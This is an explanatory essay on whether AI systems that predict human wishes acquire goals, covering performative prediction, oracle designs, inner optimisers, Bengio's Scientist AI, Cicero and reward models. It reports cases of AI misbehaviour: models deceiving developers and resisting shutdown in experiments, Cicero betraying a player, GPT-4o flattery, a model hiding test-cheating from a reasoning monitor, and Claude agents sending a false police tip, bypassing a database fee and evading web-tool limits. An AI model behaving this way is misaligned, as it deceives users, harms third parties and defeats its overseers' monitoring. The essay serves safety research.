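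Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by combining tests of behaviour with an examination of the model's internal activity. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to find its way across a grid to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance. It also fetched a key whenever it needed one to open a door, and reached the goal every time. The researchers could recover a rough map of the grid and some of the model's upcoming moves from its internal activity, and its actions broadly fitted that map.

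With the door removed and the now useless key left in place, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. It may just have learned from descriptions of games that keys are usually worth having, though an observer who saw only those moves might think it wanted keys.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection is a serious problem for anybody who wants to name a system's exact goal or give it a single score, but it matters less for the difference between forecasting donations and seeking them. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for an outcome it can't influence. If nobody acts on the predictor's three numbers, they can't influence whether the donor gives, so the predictor's score for donations is zero. Once the charity uses those numbers to choose its emails, the proof no longer guarantees a score of zero.

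## Can a system trained only to predict begin to steer events?

A forecast can change events as soon as somebody reads it, so training a system to be accurate can favour outputs that make the world easier to predict. A predictor may therefore begin to steer events without anyone deciding that it should, whereas in the charity's email system a programmer had to decide that the system should seek donations.

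### Predicting reactions as a weak form of control

Suppose a financial adviser can predict how a client will react to anything she says. The client will sell if she mentions last year's losses and hold if she mentions the ten-year average, so she can get either result by choosing which to mention. Some writers on AI therefore regard predicting how people will react to your words as a weak form of control over them. They argue that this control works slowly at first but grows if people come to rely on an adviser for most of their information.

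The question matters particularly for intent modelling, because a system that can infer what a person wants from what they have said needs little more capability to predict what they will want after hearing its answer.

Understanding people makes it possible for an adviser to control them, but it has to prefer some of their reactions to others to use that power.

A pure predictor seems to have no such preference, but it does have a measure of success, and some reactions make its predictions more successful than others do.

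### A forecast that causes a bank run

Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for predictions whose publication changes the probability of what they predict. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two examples. A forecast of inflation can help cause inflation, and a forecast that a candidate is almost certain to win may make a win less likely by persuading supporters to stay at home.

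Suppose a bank's depositors read a daily forecast of the chance of a bank run. If the forecast is 10%, most people stay calm, and a run follows 10% of the time. If the forecast is 99%, people hurry to withdraw their money, and a run follows 99% of the time. Either forecast is accurate if the forecaster publishes it.

They don't score equally well. Log loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The average losses are

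−(0.10 ln 0.10 + 0.90 ln 0.90) ≈ 0.325 for the forecast of 10%

−(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ 0.056 for the forecast of 99%

The alarming forecast does better because it creates a situation with little uncertainty. Suppose a company tests several versions of its forecasting program on similar banks and keeps the one with the lowest prediction loss after a year. It will keep the one that causes runs, even though nobody at the company wanted a run and the program needn't have planned one. But if the company repeats this selection many times, it is choosing outputs for the outcomes they bring about, which is what makes a system goal-directed.

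The same thing can happen with guesses about what people want. Suppose someone can't decide whether to accept a job. If an assistant tells them it's a toss-up, they accept half the time. If it tells them they will probably accept, they accept 90% of the time. If developers select an assistant for guessing users' decisions correctly, it will do better by influencing users to decide as it predicts.

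Rewarding accuracy may not produce accurate forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank for which three forecasts of the chance of a run remain accurate after publication: 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same average log loss, 0.325. But under the paper's formula for how depositors react, a forecaster can lower the loss to about 0.252 by announcing 97%, which causes a run about 94% of the time. The best-scoring forecast therefore makes a run likely and also overstates its probability.

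Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve this in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that rewards honesty when forecasts don't influence events can reward an inaccurate forecast when they do, even if exactly one accurate forecast exists. For questions with two possible answers, they construct rules that make the error arbitrarily small. These rules still favour one extreme among the accurate forecasts, and they penalise errors near some probabilities far more heavily than errors near others. With three possible answers, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

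### Why past data are different

Suppose the company instead trains its program on a century of old bank records. Nothing the program outputs during training can affect the bank runs of the 1930s, so training rewards it only for matching the records and does not push it to cause runs. The program may still learn from examples in the records that alarming forecasts cause panics, which would give it the knowledge needed to start a run.

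Most of a language model's original training creates no pressure to steer events, because the text it learns to predict is fixed. That pressure appears when developers use the results of the model's own outputs to train it or to choose between versions.

A published forecast can still do harm when the program trains on fixed data. Suppose the program publishes a forecast for Oesterheld and colleagues' bank, retrains on what happened, treating those outcomes as fixed, and repeats the process. If the first forecast is below 60%, later forecasts drift towards 10%, and if it is above 60%, they drift towards 90%. The program can end up causing runs most of the time, but whether it does depends on its first forecast, not on which forecast scores better.

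So a predictor can influence events without having been selected to do so. The effect on depositors in a panic may be the same either way, but the difference matters to whether the predictor has a goal. A program selected for its results might look for other ways of making the world predictable, while one that drifted into forecasting 90% has no tendency to do so.

### Earlier proposals for oracle AI

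Researchers worried about advanced AI have long discussed building an "oracle", a system that only answers questions. Many earlier proposals assumed that a superintelligence had already been built and tried to contain it, for example by cutting it off from the internet. But an oracle has to give answers to be useful, and one with a good enough model of its readers could control them through those answers.

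*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces the concern that an oracle's predictions might change outcomes to a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke. One response is to have the oracle predict a world that it can't influence. For example, its operators could hide a random share of its answers from everybody and score it only on those. The oracle then couldn't raise its score by predicting a bank run and frightening depositors into causing one, because no depositor would have seen the forecasts that were scored.

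The drawback is that such a forecast describes what happens when nobody reads it. If publishing it changes the outcome, the forecast may be wrong for its readers.

Another difficulty arises when people ask an oracle to compare options. Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 5%. The doctor asks for a prediction about each, uses whichever looks better, and scores only the prediction for the treatment used. If the oracle predicts both accurately, the doctor uses A and the oracle's average log loss is 0.67. If it instead predicts that A cures 1% of patients, the doctor uses B and never tests the false prediction about A. The loss then falls to 0.20 because B's failure is easy to predict.

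Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that ordinary scoring rules can fail in this way. One solution is to let the oracle choose the treatment and reward it for patients cured, but that turns the oracle into an agent. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes competition instead. If two oracles have the same information and each is rewarded with its own score minus the other's, making the outcome easier to predict raises both scores equally, so neither oracle gains by it.

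### Goals that training didn't ask for

A system may come out of training with goals even if training never rewarded it for its effects on the world, a possibility Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. Training is a search for parameters that give a low loss. A system with the best parameters found might itself run a search, looking through possible outputs for the one that best serves some objective. Researchers call such a system an inner optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

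Evolution is a common comparison. It selected humans for having descendants, and it produced people who plan and who want food, company and sex. Pursuing those goals led to descendants in the conditions where humans evolved, but the goals themselves weren't about descendants, and many people use contraception.

The worrying case is a network that has a goal in the world, such as getting more computers to run on, and also has an accurate model of how training works. It would predict accurately throughout training, because training alters networks that predict inaccurately. After its release, it could skew a few important forecasts to serve its goal, and its training record would be the same as that of a predictor that never skews its forecasts.

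Learning to predict people well may produce some of the machinery that an inner optimiser needs. An exact inverse planner contains a planner, and the experiment on rhymes found that a language model chose words to lead up to a later one. An inner optimiser would also need a stable goal that guides its planning across many situations. Training on past data neither rewards nor removes such a goal if the goal makes no difference to the predictions.

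In experiments, language models have deceived their developers or resisted shutdown. Those models had learned to imitate people, who do both, and most had also received training that rewarded results. The experiments are therefore poor evidence about a system trained only to predict, but they do show that unwanted goals can be hard to detect from outside.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build a predictor that avoids these problems. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain its data and give probabilities, as an idealised theoretical scientist might, without preferring any state of the world. They argue that modelling agents such as humans "does not require the modeler themselves to be an agent". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out the design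 formally.

Ordinary language models learn to continue text, including text by people who lie, boast or want to stay alive, and Bengio thinks this is one way they pick up human drives. Scientist AI would instead convert almost every training document into a record that somebody said something. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that states its product is safe. The training data record that the company said this on a certain date, and whether the product is safe remains a separate question. The system records something as fact only if it is a direct measurement, a proven statement or the output of a computer program.

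The shout outside the burning building would become a record that a person at the scene shouted those words, and the predictor would have to explain that record. It might assign a probability to each of the statements "the speaker's mother is inside" and "the speaker wants her brought out unhurt". The wish appears in the system as something to explain, like the smoke.

Separating the two kinds of statement also lets a user ask either what the speaker would say they want or what they actually want. Hardly any training data about everyday life would be in the factual form, so the system might not learn to use that form there. To address this, the design requires the predictor to also evaluate whether a claim is true whenever a record reports one. A second component, the Explainer, generates other statements that might account for the record.

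Nobody can observe an intention directly, so the predictor's answer can't be checked against a record of it. According to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, words such as "wants" can be expected to keep their ordinary meaning because the same statement has to fit many records at once, including paraphrases, contradictions and reports by different people. This constraint may be enough in practice, but inferring intent this way relies on assumptions about what people are like, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies any such inference must.

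### Training without regard to consequences

The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that developers may not reward, penalise or choose between predictors based on the expected or observed effects of people using the predictors' answers. The predictor learns to approximate the probabilities given by applying Bayes' rule to a broad prior and a fixed set of data.

The system can still learn to predict consequences. If asked what will happen after a newspaper publishes a forecast of 99%, it should answer that a run is very likely, but it isn't rewarded for causing the run. Developers can add what happened after one version's release to the training data for the next, but they must not use those outcomes to select the version that caused them. Companies would find this rule demanding, because comparing how two versions perform after release is an ordinary way to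 choose software.

The paper also gives a mathematical definition. If the only relevant difference between two equally likely possible futures is that they are mirror images, training should treat a predictor and its mirror image alike.

In the paper's example, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and publishing a prediction slightly changes the chance of each step. A predictor that itself satisfies the definition must treat left and right symmetrically, so if it nudges the marker right from −3, it must nudge it left equally hard from +3. It therefore can't drive the marker towards +5 from both sides, but it can drive it towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

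The definition thus protects only against steering towards outcomes that have an equally likely counterpart. A random number has many, but it is less clear what the counterpart would be for a future in which an AI has gained control of a data centre. The paper leaves open how many real harms the symmetry covers.

### Putting the agency in code

An explicit scaffold that people can inspect makes any decisions about outcomes. In Lu and Bengio's example, the scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the scaffold compares these estimates with limits that people have set.

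The code compares the probability of a harm with and without the action. Suppose the chance of a serious outage is 1% without the patch and 3% with it. The odds rise from 1:99 to 3:97, about threefold. If the limit is a doubling of the odds, the code blocks the patch.

The scaffold also has to deal with the bank run. It can query the predictor about what would happen after each possible announcement, and forecasts of 10% and 99% would both remain accurate once published. It then chooses between them by a stated rule, such as preferring the less harmful one, and publishes 10%. The February 2025 proposal was instead to make forecasts as if Scientist AI did not exist or could not affect the world. The newer method better acknowledges the problem, because a newspaper can't publish a forecast without influencing its readers. Choosing between two accurate forecasts means choosing between outcomes,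 and with this method people can read the rule used to choose.

### The safety bound

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proves a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

For the calculation, the designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail in place raises the chance of that event by more than a set amount, compared with the predictor never answering.

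R_shell describes the predictors that random initialisation could produce, before any training. If we sort them into narrow bands by how badly they do on the training objective, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any band.

If no band has more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. After training, the dangerous share in every band is at most the product of these two limits, C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all the bands can't be higher. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that both limits are small.

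The safety argument as a whole depends on these assumptions:

- Training multiplies the dangerous share by no more than C_bad in any band, and never reaches predictors that initialisation could not have produced.
- Dangerous predictors are rare among predictors with the same loss, including those with a very low loss.
- Training is consequence-invariant, which is the main reason to expect C_bad to be small.
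- The prior and the data are neutral, so nobody has chosen them to make an honest predictor's answers harmful.
- The guardrail would be adequate if the predictor were perfectly honest. Many releases that are each acceptable must not add up to a disaster.

The bound covers harm from a predictor with goals that nobody gave it, but not harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse an honest predictor. It also measures danger by the probabilities that the data support, so it leaves out any hazard for which the data contain no evidence.

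### Is a dangerous predictor really so rare?

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would need many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To do lasting harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve a dangerous message 100 times for each user, or 10,000 errors in the same direction. If each error has a 1% chance and they are independent, the probability of making them all is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio (2025), in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, makes the same argument with the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough at each of a hundred turns, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

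The paper presents the chatbot figure only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. This caution is needed because errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If a predictor has wrongly learned that messages in a warm tone are safe, that one mistake could cause all 10,000 errors. If it had a goal, that would also coordinate its errors. In either case, treating the errors as independent greatly overstates how rare the predictor is.

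Programs that win at Go are extremely rare among random programs, but training finds them easily when it rewards winning. The defence of Scientist AI is that its training doesn't reward harm, which makes it implausible that training would directly select for a harmful predictor. But whatever makes a network good at predicting strategic people might also make some harmful goals more common, and C_bad would then be large even though training never rewarded harm.

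Neither number can be calculated directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors with a similar loss, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. The paper also offers a fallback argument that needs neither number. If training gets close enough to the honest probabilities, and the guardrail would be adequate for those, the finished system is safe. This argument doesn't cover predictors whose training stops early, which includes every real predictor.

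The theorem therefore specifies what would have to be true for a large predictor to have no goals, but it isn't yet evidence that one would have none.

### Hidden beliefs

A predictor might also contain information that never appears in its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose a network has learned to detect that a patient is lying about their symptoms, but when asked, it gives the answer a typical doctor would give. The answer looks reasonable but doesn't mention that the patient is lying.

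Scientist AI would reason partly through statements in ordinary language, each with its own probability, so an inspector could ask about any of them. Bengio accepts that this is only a partial solution. He argues that with enough data and computing power, the system's confident answers should be correct, but it may answer "unknown" even when it has the information to answer. A guardrail can still work despite this if it blocks any action that the predictor can't confidently call safe.

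When a listener asked which part of the plan was most likely to be difficult, Bengio replied that the meaning of the system's statements might drift. In intent modelling, "she wants to leave" might come to mean "she would say that she wants to leave". The two statements agree in most records, but they differ when people hide what they want, which is when a good model of intent is most useful. Researchers could test for this drift with pairs of questions about people who have a reason to hide their intentions.

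Some hidden beliefs might never be put into words. The 2026 paper treats an inner optimiser with such beliefs as a remaining danger and relies on the bound to make it improbable, so the answer to this objection depends on R_shell and C_bad.

### Could it keep up with agents?

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Scientist AI would always lag behind laboratories whose AI can explore. Observing that two things occur together doesn't show which causes the other, and the surest way to find out is to change one of them. The post concludes that a system that never acts can't learn the right causal model.

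It makes an exception for systems that start with causal assumptions, and a reader's reply beneath it uses that exception. Causes generally come before their effects, and people are usually right when they describe what causes what. A predictor can also read about experiments people have done. This seems to be enough for understanding ordinary intentions, because human writing contains a huge amount about what people do and why. The argument is less convincing for new science, where nobody has done the experiment yet.

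Scientist AI's scaffold could run that experiment, just as it can run searches. The overall system would then actively gather information, but the predictor would still have no goal that depended on the result.

In the same post's example, an honest system asked how to cure cancer might output a plan whose first step is to build an AI agent. The plan could be accurate and still dangerous to follow. The guardrail might catch it, provided the designers' definition of harm covers what that agent would do and the guardrail can recognise the danger. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that weaker filters can't always recognise harmful requests to a stronger model. This suggests that a guardrail may need to be about as capable as the model it checks.

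The main practical objection to Scientist AI was long that customers mostly want agents. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, 80,000 Hours (2026) reports that Bengio has extended the design so that the honest predictor could serve as the basis of an agent. He also expects Scientist AI to reason better than current models in unfamiliar situations, because it would learn causes instead of imitating text. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this because AI companies would have a strong motive to adopt a method that made their models more capable. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to what they already do.

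### What has been built

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* specifies what converting documents into records must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for this. It reports no experiment on a trained Scientist AI, and several of its premises are predictions about how training will turn out, such as the claim that the system will learn to use factual statements as intended.

In the interview, recorded in April 2026, Bengio described two kinds of experiment. LawZero would train small models from scratch with the new objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. It would also adapt existing open models, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees because those models have already learned to imitate people. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model as large as those of the leading companies would cost billions.

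Some of the questions could be studied for much less money. Researchers could simulate a town whose depositors read bank forecasts, then train one small predictor on fixed records and select another by how accurate its forecasts are after depositors have read them. Based on the arithmetic, the second should come to favour 99%. If the first did too, even when it started from low forecasts, the case for consequence-invariant training would be flawed. If it didn't, the experiment would support the claim about incentives. But a test of a small network in a simulated town would be unlikely to show whether a far more capable predictor had acquired goals of its own.

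## Using a model of human wishes inside a system that acts

Scientist AI is still mostly a design, but engineers have been putting models of what people want inside other systems for years. In the simplest arrangement, one part estimates what people want or will do, and another part uses that estimate to choose actions. Developers can build and test the first part alone. The combined system's behavior depends on the acting part's objective and on how hard it searches for actions that score well.

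### Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe. They negotiate in private, write down their moves in secret, then reveal them all at once. Promises aren't binding, but hardly anybody wins without allies, so a good player has to judge what the others intend.

Meta's program Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an online league against 82 people. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* that it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

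Cicero starts with a model trained on records of human games, which predicts each player's next move from the board and the conversation so far. But a program that only imitates people is easy to exploit. In human games, a message thanking a player for agreeing to leave Paris usually follows a real agreement, so the program may leave Paris when an enemy sends that message, even if it never agreed to leave.

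So Cicero passes the predictions to a planner, which corrects them by asking which moves would be good for the player concerned:

P(move) ∝ (probability from the imitation model) × exp(value of the move / λ)

When the imitation model gives every move the same probability, this rule reduces to the noisily rational rule from inverse planning, with β = 1/λ. A large λ keeps the prediction close to what people usually do, and lowering λ shifts it toward the move that benefits the player most.

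Suppose an ally has been sending friendly messages, and the imitation model gives an 80% chance that he will keep his promise and a 20% chance that he will attack. Attacking would be worth 0.1 more to him, and λ is 0.1. Keeping the promise gets a weight of 0.8 and attacking gets 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54, so the chance of an attack rises to about 40%. In a real game, the value of each move depends on what the other players do, so the planner repeatedly revises its predictions for all seven players.

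Cicero then looks for a move that does well against these predictions, with some preference for moves a human might play. It gives its language model this planned move and one for the person it is writing to, and the language model drafts messages that fit them. Filters remove drafts that are nonsense or contradict the plan. One filter estimates how a message would change the other player's behaviour and rejects messages that would hurt Cicero's position.

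The goal of winning is built into Cicero's planner and filters. The imitation model would make the same predictions if the planner were designed to lose, just as the charity's predictor would work for somebody who wanted fewer donations. Cicero is therefore a working example of a system in which one component predicts people's moves and another uses those predictions.

Cicero is also clearly not a general agent. It can only send messages and order pieces around one map, and it measures every outcome by the final score. Its model of intent is narrow too. An "intention" is a planned move for the current turn, and the planner doesn't account for how a message might affect a friendship later in the game. Cicero can represent a player's preference for punishing a traitor over winning only through that player's moves.

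Later work gives reasons not to credit too much of Cicero's success to understanding people. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. They found that Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents through strategy but was weaker at persuasion and deception.

Cicero also used what it inferred against the people it was modelling. Meta had trained it to send messages that matched its plans, but *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England, then promised to protect England. This was good play, and England's player had agreed to play a game that allows deception. The same behaviour would be a serious fault in an assistant, and a better model of England's wishes would only have made the deception more effective.

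### Reward models

Developers train a reward model to score how helpful an answer is or how considerate a rescue is, because no rule determines this the way the rules of Diplomacy determine who is winning.

They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, gives each answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer A:

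P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will choose each one. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer would not change these probabilities. Training uses the logarithmic scoring rule to adjust the model so that the choices people made become as likely as possible.

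This is again the noisily rational rule, with two options and β set to 1. It assumes that people tend to choose what they want and that their mistakes are random, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say any observer needs. If people regularly choose the longer answer because it looks thorough, the reward model will learn that they want length.

Disagreement among people limits how well a reward model can agree with them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that its reward model predicted the choices of people outside its training group about 70% of the time. Two people in the training group agreed about 73% of the time.

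Newer tests use comparisons with clearer answers. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model picks the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the previous version of the test, and the best systems at its release were right a little more than three quarters of the time. A few weeks later, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported a score above 84% for a model with only 8 billion parameters. However, the test covers subjects such as factual accuracy and mathematics as well as matters of taste, so a high score doesn't mean that a model can predict what a particular person wants.

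### What happens when a system searches for a high score

A reward model that scores nearly every option correctly can still lead a system to choose a terrible one if the system searches through enough options. Suppose a reward model scores rescue plans, and once in a thousand plans it gives an excellent score to a disastrous one. A system that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan, but one that considers ten thousand will almost certainly find one, and will choose it because it picks the plan with the highest score.

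Yudkowsky's hypothetical Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and the device strongly avoids any future in which the user presses it. In his example, the user reaches for the button after a gas main explodes, but a burning beam kills them first. The button would measure regret well enough if the device weren't searching for futures where it stays unpressed.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to write summaries that scored highly on a reward model, which predicted which summaries people would prefer. People preferred the results at first, but liked them less as training pushed the score higher. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices. Some of the most heavily optimised summaries were strings of agitated, misspelt phrases.

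Measuring this carefully would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons it had labelled, then optimised answers against the smaller models while tracking how the gold model scored those answers.

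One of their methods was simply to generate n answers and keep the one the small model liked best. They measured how far this moves a system from its ordinary behaviour by a distance d, whose square is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α describes how much the search helps at first, and β describes how quickly it starts to do harm (this β is unrelated to the one in inverse planning). The table shows the formula's results for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

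| Number of answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.86 |
| 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In this example, choosing among 148 answers gives the best result, and choosing among 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. The small model's score keeps rising throughout, so somebody who watched only that score would see steady improvement. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, which followed the formula d × (α − β ln d). Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall.

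These results are from 2022 and concern small models, and a simulated judge isn't a person. But the problem has continued with much stronger systems. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users found that it had started to flatter them and agree with almost anything. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on whether ChatGPT users gave answers a thumbs-up, which had probably weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. Early tests with users had looked good, but the company withdrew the update within days. The new signal did predict what people would approve of on the spot, but those who later complained about the flattery wanted something else.

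Better accuracy may not be enough. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still be poor for training a system. If it scores the answers the system usually produces at 0.50 and 0.51, the system learns very slowly which is better. A less accurate model that gives them more widely separated scores can produce better results in the same training time.

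Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe a more worrying version of the problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They had GPT-4o read the written reasoning of another model that was learning to program. That model sometimes planned openly to cheat on its tests, and GPT-4o was good at noticing. When the researchers made GPT-4o's verdict part of the reward, the model learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and often went on cheating, which made GPT-4o less useful for detecting them.

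The usual defence is to penalise a system for moving away from its starting behaviour. This keeps it close to where the reward model had most of its training examples and its scores are most reliable. With that penalty, the best possible system chooses each answer with probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Cicero's planner used the same formula to predict other players.

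### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay is partly about whether such a component now exists for human values in general. Barnett describes a step between understanding what people want and caring about it. He calls this step value identification, which means producing an explicit function that takes an outcome and returns how good it is. A machine that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing, so nobody else could use its understanding. The function has to give answers that people can read and other programs can use.

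Barnett argues that GPT-4 is close to being an adequate "human value function". Anyone can ask it whether a described outcome is good or bad, and its answers are about as sensible as an ordinary person's. He expected later models, which would also handle images and other media, to be adequate. He says explicitly that having such a function wouldn't make an AI care about the function's answers.

Barnett also defends the standard of "about as good as a human". In the burning building story, the judgements that make the wish so complicated are already in the user's brain. He concludes that granting the wish does not require an ideal morality that ordinary people lack. He thinks a model that can reproduce those ordinary judgements has done much of what MIRI described as difficult.

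Yudkowsky replied that the complexity of wishes matters at a later step than prediction, when all that detail has to get into the AI's preferences. He argued that this is harder and more dangerous than getting a single bit in, and that having a model that can describe the detail doesn't put it into the AI's preferences. Soares recalled that people had taken for granted that an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what they value, and that the hard part was making it care.

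One reader, trying to identify what the two sides disagreed about, suggested that if GPT-4 can say what is good, a programmer can point to human values with the short instruction "ask GPT-4 what's good" instead of writing out all the detail. Barnett accepted this as a fair summary of his side. Bensinger answered that "dial a random phone number and ask" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. He wanted a specific way of using GPT-4 that would make a powerful AI safer.

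Others thought the comparison unfair. A stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can read the whole context, answer thousands of questions a minute, and might be part of the system that makes the decision. These advantages don't remove the difficulty with searching. A planner that aims for outcomes GPT-4 rates as good will succeed by finding plans whose descriptions GPT-4 rates as good, whatever the plans would do. The same planner could fool the stranger too. So human-level judgement may be good enough for answering questions about ordinary outcomes, but not for serving as the target of a very powerful search. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better judgement than a human's, but the experiments on reward models suggest that how accurate a judge needs to be depends on the system searching for plans it will approve.

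A system could also make plans for some other reason and then use a model of human wishes to decide whether to reject any of them, which is how Scientist AI's predictor would work as a guardrail. If the planner never trains on the model's outputs and proposes only a few plans, it is much less likely to exploit the model's errors.

Both sides accept that a system could know what people value without pursuing it. Barnett needs this for his function to be a separate part that other programs can consult, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger need it to argue that knowing what people value doesn't make a system care about it. None of them defends the goal claim. They disagree about how much of the difficulty lay in getting a usable statement of human values, and therefore about how reassuring GPT-4 should be.

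Another participant in the same discussion asked how anybody knows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them, as the earlier arguments assume. Developers trained GPT-4 on rewards as well as text, so its sensible answers come from a model already pushed towards behaving well. A second participant pointed out that a reward model starts out as a trained language model, so the part that directs training can use whatever the language model knows about people. This makes it harder to separate a system's knowledge from its preferences. A third thought that current models do care about their users' wishes in some sense, but that it was an open question whether this would survive much stronger optimisation. That view fits how these models behave in ordinary use and, if correct, makes GPT-4 a poor example of a value function with no preferences.

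### Agents that don't do what people meant

Also, some systems are good at getting things done but disregard what people intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases involving several Claude models. In each case, one can ask whether the model failed to work out what people wanted, or worked it out and did something else.

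*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms in general. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the police tip form, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The website marked the tip as spam and never passed it on to detectives.

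This may have been a failure to infer intent. The list of forbidden actions was obviously meant to keep the tests from affecting other people, and a false tip goes against that purpose without breaking any rule on the list. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anybody, but that doesn't show that the model was unable to recognise the problem. Llama-3.1-8B correctly judged that Mary was unaware of the mould in her crisps and still predicted that she would report it. Haiku may likewise have had the knowledge and not used it. One way to find out would be to show a fresh copy of the model the instructions and the completed form, and ask whether the people running the test would want it to press "submit". If it reliably answered no, inference wasn't the main problem.

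Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping just before submission. If the task included stopping there, the model had to infer very little about what people wanted.

The cases about restricted data are harder to explain as misunderstandings. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 used an access credential from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee. The fee made the agency's wishes clear. The researcher presumably wanted the data, but probably not obtained this way. The model followed the researcher's written request but neglected the agency's wishes and what the researcher would have said if asked. Other models used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their web tool.

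Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. To do this, a model has to detect an obstacle, but it doesn't have to identify the reason for it. A blocked page might be a deliberate rule or a technical fault, and a good assistant should often work around a fault. So working around a restriction with an obvious purpose, such as a fee, is better evidence that a model wasn't guided by people's wishes than working around one that might be accidental.

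These examples don't show how common the behaviour is. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic didn't say how many incidents there were or in what share of runs they occurred. The company judged the real-world effects minimal.

### Testing which failure it was

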